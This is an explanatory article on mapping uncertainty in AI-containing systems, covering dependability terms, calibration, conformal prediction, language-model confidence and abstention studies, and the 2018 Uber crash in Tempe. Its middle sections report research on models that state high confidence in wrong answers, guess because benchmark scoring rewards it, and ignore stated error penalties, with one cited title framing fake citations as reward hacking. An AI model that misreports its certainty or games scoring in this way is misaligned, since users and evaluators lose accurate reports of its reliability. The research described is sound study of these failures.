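# Mapping uncertainty in systems that contain AI: how small errors spread and where blind spots sit

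## What an AI-containing system is and how its faults go unseen

An AI-containing system combines at least one learned model, a program whose behaviour comes from data rather than hand-written rules, with other software, hardware or people. Examples include a driverless car and a hospital alert that a nurse reads. The system's parts, including people such as the nurse, are its components, and each takes inputs and gives outputs. An interface is the point where one component hands information to another. An operator is a person who supervises, directs or repairs the system while it runs. Mapping uncertainty in such a system means finding out which components can be wrong, under what conditions, whether anything would show the error, and what effects it would have further along.

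Dependability engineers developed much of this vocabulary for conventional computers, before modern AI. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, published in 2004 by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, is the standard reference. Its definitions also apply to systems that contain AI because they cover everything from single logic gates to networks with human operators. Every component is itself a system with components of its own, and the analyst stops dividing where the inner structure is invisible or of no interest. In practice, analysts often treat a neural network as a single undivided component.

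### From fault to failure

In an invented example, a barrier controls when forklifts can cross a warehouse lane that people also use. A camera films the lane, and a classifier, which is a learned model that sorts images into classes, labels each frame "person" or "clear" with a confidence between 0 and 1. The barrier stays down unless a forklift is waiting to cross. When one is waiting, a decision rule, a few lines of ordinary code, keeps the barrier down if the label is "person" and raises it if the label is "clear" with a confidence of at least 0.9. If the label is "clear" with lower confidence, the rule sends the frame to a human supervisor, who decides whether to raise the barrier.

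Suppose the engineers collected their training images in summer, when everyone in the lane wore an orange vest, and the classifier came to rely on the orange. That reliance is a fault, meaning a defect in the system. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault dormant while it has no effect, which can last for months. In November a visitor in a grey coat walks into the lane. The new input activates the fault, and the classifier outputs "clear, 0.97". This output is an error, meaning a wrong internal state. If no forklift were waiting, the barrier would stay down and the next frame would overwrite the value. In this case a forklift is waiting, so the rule, working exactly as its programmers wrote it, raises the barrier with a person in the lane. This is a failure, meaning wrong service that a user can observe.

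An error propagates when it passes from one component to those that use its output. What to call each step depends on where the analyst draws the boundary. If the boundary is around the decision rule, the classifier's failure is an external fault. For the forklift driver, who deals with the system as a whole, nothing has failed until the barrier moves. People who disagree about what failed in an accident may therefore be drawing the boundary in different places.

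Learned models fit one part of the scheme awkwardly. According to Avižienis and colleagues, a service fails either because it departs from its specification or because the specification did not properly describe what the system was for. With ordinary code, someone can usually look up which happened. A learned component's specification is a set of training examples, as the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out, and it is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. The classifier broke no written requirement about grey coats, because none existed.

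### Two kinds of uncertainty, and a dispute about them

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in the world that more data of the same kind would not remove. On a wet evening, a dark patch in the frame may be a person or a shadow, and footage of another thousand wet evenings from the same camera would not settle which. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, which more data or a better model could reduce. The grey coat is an example. Engineers care about the difference because it helps them decide what to spend money on. The National Academies advise them to split a classifier's error rate along these lines. If accuracy is still rising as the training set grows, more data will help. If the trouble is noisy sensors or careless labelling, they should fix those, though some error will remain because a camera cannot see round a corner.

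Some researchers find the division between chance and epistemic uncertainty unclear, for several reasons. One is that it depends on the model. A coin toss is the textbook case of chance, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that anyone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance, which would make the uncertainty epistemic. A heat-sensing camera might likewise reduce the uncertainty in the wet-evening example. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) treats the line as a decision about where to stop refining the analysis, and adds a separate category, ontological uncertainty, for doubt about whether the variables and classes are adequate. For example, a classifier that can output only "person" or "clear" has no right answer for a fallen pallet.

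The published definitions also contradict each other. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, imagine a model that must predict a yes-or-no outcome and has ruled out every hypothesis except "certainly yes" and "certainly no". Under one definition in use, epistemic uncertainty is the disagreement between the remaining hypotheses, which is at its maximum here, but under another it depends on how many hypotheses remain and is close to zero.

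For the warehouse, the most telling objection comes from a construction in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026). A hidden coin flip fixes the labels in region B. All the training data comes from region A, where the labels are random and unrelated to that flip. A question about region B then carries one bit of uncertainty, which a single observation from region B would remove but no amount of data from region A can reduce. The field's standard formula counts this uncertainty as wholly epistemic, even though the standard definition of epistemic uncertainty, "what more training data would remove", excludes it. Young's solution is to specify which data would be added. In the warehouse, more summer footage will never teach the classifier about grey coats, but some winter footage might.

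Researchers still disagree about the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that the two terms have been used for too many different concepts. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, cite a defence by Sale and colleagues, who blame particular mathematical frameworks rather than the distinction itself. I think the distinction, put in plain words, is still useful for most engineering purposes, as long as anyone who calls uncertainty "reducible" also says what would reduce it.

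### Known and unknown conditions

Safety engineers for road vehicles sort driving conditions into a grid. It comes from ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise although no part has malfunctioned, and ISO (2022) calls its cells the four scenario areas. With the warehouse filled in, the grid looks like this:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known to the engineers** | A person in an orange vest, by day | A wet evening, when the engineers know the classifier does badly |
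| **Unknown to the engineers** | A child in an orange raincoat: nobody thought of it, and the label is right anyway | A visitor in a grey coat |

Engineers work to move conditions out of the bottom right cell. According to Ansys' *What is SOTIF*, they first discover a hazardous condition, which makes it known, and then either improve the system or keep it away from that condition. They never empty the cell. The standard therefore also requires evidence that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptable, as well as monitoring once the vehicles are on the road, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025).

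That grid records what the engineers know. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) instead sorts a model's mistakes by the confidence the running system shows. It calls a mistake made with low confidence a known unknown and one made with high confidence an unknown unknown. In the paper's example, the training pictures contain black dogs, white cats and brown cats. Colour alone separates the classes perfectly, so the model labels a white dog "cat" with high confidence. The paper's search method assumes that such mistakes cluster, with all the white dogs in one place, rather than occurring at random.

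A blind spot is a condition under which a component or person can be wrong while nothing in the system signals doubt. Even if engineers know about the condition, it remains a blind spot until something in the running system gives a warning.

Low reported uncertainty is therefore ambiguous. The classifier outputs "clear, 0.97" for both an empty lane and a grey coat, and neither the rule nor the supervisor can tell the two cases apart. Worse, people take few precautions where confidence is high, which is why *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) treats confident mistakes as the serious ones. The warehouse supervisor sees only doubtful frames, so she never reviews the classifier's confident mistakes.

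Calibration, the match between stated confidence and the observed rate of being right, helps less than one might hope. Say the classifier gives "clear, 0.97" for 10,000 frames, and 300 of them contain a person. It is right 97 percent of the time, so at that level its calibration is perfect. All 300 may still be grey coats, and it may miss every grey coat that comes along. An average over all conditions can hide a condition in which the model is always wrong. (How to measure a model's uncertainty is a subject of its own.)

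A novelty detector, which is meant to raise an alarm when an input is unlike the training data, has the same weakness. The National Academies explain that a deep network learns to represent only the features its training task requires, so an object that is new in some other respect can look familiar. Engineers can test the detector on novelties they have thought of, but they cannot check before deployment whether those resemble the ones the detector will encounter.

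### Cascades, common causes and coupling

Several components can fail together in two ways. In a cascade, one component's failure causes others to fail. For example, the barrier jams, forklifts queue into the loading bay, and the loading schedule collapses. In a common-cause failure, several components fail because of one shared cause, and none of them causes the others to fail. If the warehouse adds a second camera with a copy of the same classifier, both will miss the grey coat. A buffer between components can stop a cascade but not a common-cause failure, whereas a second sensor that works on a different principle might help with the latter. The two are easy to confuse afterwards because both appear in the record as several failures close together. Avižienis and colleagues add that faults with a common cause usually produce similar errors, which comparing the components will not catch.

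How fast a cascade runs depends on coupling. Tightly coupled components have no slack or buffer between them, so a change in one reaches the next before anyone can intervene. Loosely coupled components have time, spare stock or a human check between them. The coupling is tight at the warehouse barrier, which rises as soon as a confident "clear" arrives if a forklift is waiting. Showing the frame on the supervisor's screen for ten seconds before the barrier rises would loosen the coupling but would also slow every forklift.

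After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that major accidents are inevitable in systems that combine tight coupling with interactive complexity, meaning sequences of interaction that are unfamiliar, unplanned or invisible. Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of the book, gives his test for a "system accident", which is that the designers did not anticipate how the failures would interact. Perrow calls these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, whatever safety measures people add, and not because they are frequent.

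The main objection to Perrow's claim is that it is too pessimistic. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, starts from the same features as Perrow but, as *High reliability organizations* (2019) notes, has more confidence that people can manage them. She treats safety as a problem of control, in which engineers should constrain how components interact and stop relying on backups for parts that might break. Perrow's claim that accidents are "inevitable but not frequent" is also hard to test, since a long run without accidents does not refute it. It is more useful as a guide to where to look than as a forecast. Leveson's approach requires engineers to foresee the interactions they mean to constrain, which is harder when a learned component has an undiscovered blind spot.

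### Why testing the parts is not enough

The warehouse could test its components one at a time, and every one would pass. The camera is sharp, the classifier scores well on held-back images from the same summer, the rule follows its specification, and the supervisor spots the person in 99 of 100 frames. The visitor is still in danger, because the rule never sends the supervisor the visitor's frame, the one that needs her. Leveson, in the trade magazine Control, described accidents that happen "even though nothing failed", because of the design and the way components interact.

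Evaluations of AI have a similar gap. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need to Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that many of them examine the underlying model, or each component separately, and pay less attention to how components reinforce or counteract each other. (They use "cascade" more broadly, for any effects that accumulate along the chain, whether or not a component fails.)

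Uncertainties can also interact, so that two errors that are harmless separately cause a failure together. Cámara, Calinescu and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing the Uncertainty Interaction Problem in Software-intensive Systems*, modelled a news website that takes action, such as starting another server, when its response time reaches 40 milliseconds. The model has two sources of uncertainty: the sensor slightly misreads the response time, and the software rounds the reading, in their test to the nearest multiple of 30. If the true response time is 46 milliseconds, rounding alone gives 60, and the site acts, as it should. If the sensor reads 44 instead and the software doesn't round, the site still acts because 44 is above 40. But with both errors, 44 rounds to 30 and the site does nothing.

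Over the paper's simulated run, the accumulated gap between true and recorded response times was 217 with rounding alone, 380 with sensor error alone and 584 with both. The combined error was therefore no larger than the sum of the separate errors, 597. The danger is at the threshold, where a modest combined error can flip a decision. In *Uncertainty Interaction in Software-intensive Systems (UNISON)*, a 2026 meeting report, Cámara, Mirandola and Tei count an interaction as relevant if the uncertainties together push the system across a decision boundary that no smaller set of them would cross, or make the crossing much more likely, and if that affects what the system is required to do. Their example is a hospital robot with a crude map and a rough estimate of its battery charge. The map leads to collisions, and recovering from them uses energy. The robot could replan and still arrive if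 its battery reading were accurate, but with both uncertainties it may run out of charge on the way.

Anyone responsible for a system like these has four jobs. Surfacing uncertainty means making doubts visible to someone who can act on them, including doubts about unwritten assumptions. In the warehouse, this means discovering the problem with grey coats before a visitor is exposed to it. Locating uncertainty means finding the component or interface where it arises or disappears, here the rule that withholds confident frames from the supervisor. Tracking it means following it over time, because a system's inputs, behaviour or accuracy can drift, as when winter coats replace summer vests. Modelling its spread means working out how a given error will affect later steps, including how often a wrong label will occur while a forklift is waiting.

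## How well models report their own doubt

The supervisor in the warehouse example sees a frame only when the classifier's confidence is below 0.9, so her check depends on that number. Researchers can test such numbers by giving a model questions with known answers, recording how sure it is of each answer, and counting how often it is right. In 2025 and 2026 they ran many of these experiments on language models, which generate text. Reported confidence helps predict whether an answer is right, but how much it helps depends heavily on the questions, and it doesn't reflect some errors at all.

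### Calibration and its error measure

The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. An analyst sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

Here n is the total number of answers and n_b the number in bin b. For an invented model with 1,000 answers, the sum looks like this:

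| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Share right | Gap | Gap × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 200 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 300 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 500 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.12, and most of it comes from the highest-confidence bin, so it is risky to skip checking the confident answers. The bin's average may also hide a kind of question on which the model does far worse, like the grey coats in the warehouse.

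*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai et al., 2026) notes that a model that is always wrong and always states 0 percent confidence has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, while a model that is always right but always states 0 percent confidence has the largest possible ECE. ECE therefore measures how well a model reports its confidence and is a poor guide to how good its answers are.

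The result also shifts with the choice of bins. For that reason, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ranks models by the Brier score, which is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of being right and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a model gets its best expected score by stating its true chance of being right: a model with a 70 percent chance can expect a score of 0.21 if it states 0.7 and 0.30 if it states 1. But the Brier score mixes calibration with knowledge. Random guessing among four options, with a stated confidence of 25 percent each time, is perfectly calibrated and still scores 0.1875.

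### Ensembles and the entropy split

A single confidence value doesn't show whether the doubt comes from randomness in the world or from too little training data. Engineers try to separate the two with an ensemble. They train several models on the same task, starting each from different random settings or giving each a different part of the data, and average their predictions. The models should agree where the training data settle the answer, but may disagree elsewhere.

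The arithmetic uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is. For a yes-or-no question with probability p of "yes", the entropy in bits is H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p). It is 0 when the answer is certain and 1 when p is 0.5. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Aleatoric to Epistemic*, a survey of such techniques, give the standard formula, which amounts to this:

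entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the separate predictions + disagreement

Suppose two classifiers process the same frame, and one gives "person" a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.1. Their average is 0.5, so the total entropy is 1 bit. Each prediction alone has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and the remaining 0.53 bits measure the disagreement between them. Now suppose both classifiers give 0.5. The average and total entropy are the same as before, but each prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, so the disagreement is zero. An engineer who kept only the average could not distinguish the two cases. In the first, the training data do not determine the answer, and adding footage of similar scenes might resolve the disagreement. In the second, both classifiers find the frame itself ambiguous, and a better camera may help more than additional footage.

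Researchers usually interpret average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and disagreement as epistemic, so the disputes over those terms apply here too. An ensemble reveals doubts on which its members differ, but members trained on the same data can share a blind spot. For example, several networks trained on the same summer footage may all learn to rely on orange vests and give "person" a probability of 0.03 for a visitor in a grey coat. Disagreement is then zero and total entropy only 0.19 bits. Training and storage requirements also grow in proportion to the number of models.

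### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns the output of any model, good or bad, into a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. With 99 labelled frames and a target of at most 10 percent errors, the warehouse engineers would apply it as follows.

1. They set aside 99 frames that the classifier has never trained on, and label them by hand.
2. They give each frame a score, which is one minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct label. A high score means a bad prediction.
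3. They sort the scores and take the 90th smallest, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Say it is 0.6.
4. For each new frame, the system outputs every label whose score would be 0.6 or less, meaning every label with a probability of at least 0.4.

A frame with "clear" at 0.97 gets the single label "clear". A frame with "clear" at 0.55 and "person" at 0.45 gets both labels, and the supervisor should look at it.

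The method makes one assumption, exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 99 old frames and the new one is equally likely. The new frame's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90 percent chance of falling in the first 90. This holds even if the classifier is inaccurate, though a poor classifier produces more sets with both labels. The 90 percent is an average over possible draws of the 99 frames. For one particular draw, the true rate is typically within about three percentage points of 90 percent.

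The assumption fails in November. Suppose that 30 percent of the winter frames show a person in a grey coat, and that the classifier gives each of them "clear, 0.97". The correct label then has a score of 0.97, well above the cut-off, so the set always leaves it out. If the method still covers 90 percent of the other frames, overall coverage falls to 63 percent. The output doesn't show this drop, because each grey-coat frame still gets a one-label set. Recalibrating on winter frames would restore the guarantee, but someone would first have to notice the change and label new frames. The cut-off would then rise to about 0.97, and nearly every frame, including those of an empty lane, would get both labels, which accurately reflects what the classifier can distinguish in winter.

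Even if the environment doesn't change, the permitted 10 percent of errors may be spread unevenly, and could all involve people in grey coats.

### Reading doubt from a language model

A language model can word an answer in many ways, which makes its uncertainty harder to measure than a classifier's. Researchers estimate it from three main signals.

Token probability is the measure of doubt taken most directly from the model's computation. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact string. But many strings have the same meaning. If the model divides its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital is Paris", each answer looks doubtful even though the model gives Paris a high probability overall. Some companies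 also withhold these probabilities from outside users.

The simplest way to measure a model's doubt is to ask it for its confidence as a percentage. This works on any model, but the number is itself generated text. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, stated near-maximum confidence over 90 percent of the time, whether they were right or wrong. The entropy of their token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in the models it examined, one direction in the space of internal activity carried well-calibrated information about accuracy, and the direction for stated confidence was almost perpendicular to it. The models therefore contained better information about their errors than their stated confidence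 conveyed.

Repeated sampling means asking the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and seeing whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy refines this by comparing meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled ten answers to each question and put two answers in the same cluster if each implied the other. The entropy then follows from the clusters. In the version that *HalluScan* (2026) sets out, p_k is the share of answers in cluster k:

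semantic entropy = −Σ p_k log p_k

When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, it sometimes correctly answered KRAS G12C and sometimes wrongly answered KRAS G12D. If seven out of ten answers were KRAS G12C and three were KRAS G12D, the semantic entropy would be 0.88 bits. If all ten answers meant the same thing, it would be zero, even if their wording differed.

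Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, semantic entropy ranked a wrong answer as more doubtful than a right one 79 percent of the time, where 50 percent is chance. Plain token entropy and a trained detector that read the model's internal state each scored 69 percent, and the detector did worse on kinds of questions missing from its training. The models date from 2023, so the exact figures may not hold for newer ones. Semantic entropy also depends on grouping answers by meaning, which can go wrong. When some answers gave the launch year of a television service and others gave the full date, the method counted them as different meanings and reported doubt where there was none.

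### Stated confidence in recent tests

ConfidenceBench is a fairly clean test of stated confidence. ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions, kept them private, and put them to 15 models three times each. Some required arithmetic or spatial reasoning, some asked for a particular word in a well-known book, and some were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score, 0.103. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. Guessing at random and stating 25 percent confidence each time would score 0.1875. Five models did worse than that, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newer models, came last with 0.367.

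The paper concludes that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated. Its figures only weakly support this for the top two models, because the difference between them is smaller than the variation between runs. The evidence is stronger lower in the ranking, where Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Nano both answered about 70 percent of the questions correctly but had ECEs of 0.198 and 0.083.

Those numbers are a poor guide to calibration on other questions. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested some of the same models on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. GPT-5 Mini had an ECE of 0.580 there, compared with 0.091 on ConfidenceBench, and GPT-5 Nano had 0.479, compared with 0.083. The prompts also differed, because Wang and colleagues announced penalties for wrong answers, but wording alone is unlikely to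 explain a sixfold change. A claim that a model is well calibrated is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which questions were used.

Most users never ask a model for its confidence as a percentage, so they see only the hedging it adds unprompted. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) measured this hedging by giving five open-weight models 142 factual questions in two forms, one complete and one without the key reference. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined on 34 percent of the incomplete questions and answered the rest. Removing the reference raised the error rate among answers from 39 to 52 percent, but hedging increased only slightly. Hedges such as "I think" or "might" appeared in 22 percent of wrong answers to complete questions and 27 percent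 of wrong answers to incomplete ones. Overall, three quarters of wrong answers had no hedge.

The design probably exaggerates the problem somewhat. The instructions were to answer concisely, which discourages hedging, and the models ran with little or no step-by-step reasoning. Still, only 6 percent of the answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing context or specified which chief, team or city the model had assumed, though doing so would have taken few words.

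### Selective answering

A system can use its confidence to decide when to decline to answer. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Neither is informative alone, because a system that declines every difficult question will have a low selective risk.

How confident a model should be before it answers depends on how bad an error would be. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points. Answering has a higher expected score than declining only when the probability of being right is above λ / (1 + λ). This threshold is 50 percent when λ is 1 and about 91 percent when λ is 10.

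Wang and colleagues built their test, RiskEval, on this rule. They told ten models the penalty, which ranged up to 100, and let them answer or decline. The models answered nearly everything on Humanity's Last Exam, whatever the penalty. Telling them to use their own confidence in the decision made almost no difference. When the researchers applied the rule themselves, using each model's stated confidence, all ten scores improved. GPT-5 Nano's rose from −0.69 to just below zero, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty.

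Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that models can judge their own uncertainty but fail to act on it. The scores could also mean that the models judge their uncertainty less well than this suggests. At penalties of 10 or more, even with the outside rule, every model still scored below zero, the score for declining every question. Too many wrong answers came with a confidence above the threshold.

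*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) argues for a closer link between confidence and action. In its experiment, models were given 1,000 four-option questions twice, the second time with a fifth option to decline. The experiment tested whether confidence predicted declining after controlling for question difficulty. The two positions may be compatible, because a model could decline the questions it is least sure about and still ignore a penalty in the prompt if its usual threshold for declining does not change.

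### Do scoring rules teach models to guess?

Kalai and colleagues suggest that models often guess instead of declining to answer because of how benchmarks are scored. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so a guess can only help, however unlikely it is to be right. Only one of the ten influential benchmarks they reviewed gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. Developers use these scores to select models, which favors models that guess.

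Two OpenAI models show what such scoring rewards. Kalai and colleagues ran both on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last two columns follow from their figures:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 36.8% | 57% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 97.4% | 79% |

A leaderboard that counts only right answers puts o4-mini first, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong ones.

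Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model's error rate right after its initial training on text is at least roughly the share of training examples that occur only once. If 20 percent of 100 million examples occur once, the lower bound for birthdays is about 18 percent. Later training could teach the model to decline to answer in those cases, but the scoring discourages this.

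Their remedy is to state the scoring rule in the question. If declining earns 0.75 points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75 percent likely to be right. They tested this on four leading models, with and without a simple safeguard that generates two answers and declines if the two disagree. Under ordinary scoring the safeguard looked harmful, lowering GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42. When the prompt stated a 1-point penalty for errors, the safeguard raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models without the safeguard scored lower than if they had declined every question.

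Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, argue that a language model only continues patterns of text, has no internal state that marks the limits of its knowledge, and so cannot choose to withhold an answer. They attribute false answers to the architecture and hold that only an external checker, which compares each claim with a structured store of facts, can remove them. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues instead that false answers are avoidable because models can decline to answer. The evidence is against the strong form of Ackermann and Emanuilov's claim. GPT-5-mini declined 63 percent of the time, and researchers have found information about accuracy inside models.

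Declining to answer may be a learned pattern with little connection to doubt. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) told 12 versions of four small open models to decline when their chance of being right fell below a set threshold. At a threshold of 75 percent, they declined 20 percent of questions. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised that to 91 percent, but with the line in place, moving the threshold from 50 to 90 percent changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without the line, some models declined a question at a low threshold and then answered it at a higher one, which no consistent policy would allow. Moon also supplied the probability that a candidate answer was right, so that the models only had to compare two numbers. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they averaged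 0.04.

The models in Moon's main test have 3 to 8 billion parameters, while the large models that Kalai and colleagues tested did decline to answer more often as the threshold rose. Size or training may account for the difference. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) also points out that Kalai and colleagues name both inability and incentive as causes but never separate them by experiment. The incentive argument explains why developers would end up with models that guess, but it is still unknown how much guessing would stop under better scoring.

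Some evaluators have already changed their scoring. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists a net score for its AA-Omniscience test that subtracts wrong answers but does not penalize refusals. On the same test, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79 percent, and Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 percent. LFM3-1.7B, apparently a tiny model, is close behind at 8 percent, presumably because it declines many questions. Its hallucination rate should therefore be reported with the share of questions it answered.

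### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A detector of unfamiliar inputs flags those the model may not be fit to answer at all, whereas the methods described so far measure doubt about an answer. A common kind stores the network's internal representation of each training example, measures how far a new input lies from its nearest neighbours, and raises an alarm beyond a set distance. Other kinds raise an alarm when the model's confidence is low or when the members of an ensemble disagree strongly. The engineer chooses the alarm threshold, often by setting an acceptable rate of false alarms on familiar inputs, say 5 percent.

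Measuring distance has the weakness that the National Academies described. If the classifier has reduced each frame to "orange or no orange", a frame with a grey coat will be very close to frames of empty lanes, so measuring distance won't flag it. A detector that works from the raw image might catch the coat, but it would also react to puddles and changes of light.

Researchers can test whether a language model admits ignorance by asking it about things they have invented. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes such a test, with 57 models and 200 made-up names of bacterial species. The prompt asked how much the model knew about each species and allowed the reply "NA", but in 34 percent of replies the model claimed some knowledge. Rates for individual models ranged from 0.5 to 92 percent. GPT-5 Nano had the lowest rate, though it had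 been badly miscalibrated on Humanity's Last Exam, so recognising an invented name and judging an answer to a hard question seem to be different abilities. A model that replied "NA" to everything would get full marks on invented names, so the test also needs real but obscure species to show whether a model can tell the two apart.

### Errors that leave no trace

Every signal in this section, apart from the labelled calibration cases, comes from the model or from copies of it. This sets a limit that no formula can remove. If an empty lane and a grey coat produce the same output and internal state, any score computed from them will also be the same. Repeated sampling has the same limit. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026), which draws 25 samples per prompt to test semantic entropy for blindness, notes that the measure depends only on the model's own distribution of outputs. A model that has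 learned a common misconception will repeat it in all 25 samples, giving an entropy of zero. Farquhar and colleagues accept this and claim only to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary.

The limit matters more when a larger share of errors are consistent. Farquhar and colleagues argue that arbitrary errors were a principal kind in the models they studied, because a method suited only to those errors beat methods that could in principle catch other kinds. The share of arbitrary errors may shrink as models improve, if training removes them before consistent ones. None of these experiments measures whether that share shrinks.

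Finding consistent errors takes information from outside the model, such as a heat sensor over the lane, a reference database or a person who checks. Even with an outside check, it matters what data was used to set the thresholds. Moon used labelled answers from one set of trivia questions to set a threshold for declining to answer. On another set, at a threshold of 75 percent, this method did worse than the "I abstain" instruction alone.

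The easiest check to add at the warehouse is to send the supervisor a random sample of the frames that the classifier labels clear with high confidence. If 3 percent of those frames contain a person, a sample of 100 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one such frame. If only 1 in 10,000 does, the sample needs about 30,000 frames for the same chance, and the supervisor still has to notice the person when that frame comes up.

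## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe: doubt lost between software modules

On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road outside any crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona (KPBS, 2019). The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own sensors and driving software, and an operator sat in the driver's seat. The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away, and the software tracked her until the car hit her. But it never classified her as a pedestrian, and it predicted a collision only in the last 1.2 seconds.

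A model's uncertainty can prevent an accident only if it reaches a component that can act on it. In the Uber car, the software that classified objects showed signs of uncertainty, but very little of it reached the software that planned the car's path.

### The last six seconds

The driving software worked in stages. A perception stage combined data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". A prediction stage then estimated where each object would go, and a planner chose the car's path and speed.

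*Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), explains how the software predicted where objects would go. Each label could have a goal attached, such as the assumption that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. The software combined this goal with the object's earlier positions. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as standing still and ignored it unless it was already in the car's path. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions.

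The agency's final report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the sequence of labels and predictions for Herzberg:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
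| 3.8 to 2.7 | Several switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the planner produced a path that steered to the right of her and would have missed her if she had stayed where she was. At 1.2 seconds that path was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency but did not brake. Uber's engineers, worried about false alarms, had programmed a one-second pause before any hard braking so that the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over. The operator got no alert when the pause began, and the car travelled about 19 metres during it.

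After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision altogether. It was too late for that, so 0.2 seconds before impact the car sounded an alert and started a plan to slow down gently. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The car had lost some speed before then, but only because it was preparing to turn right at the next intersection.

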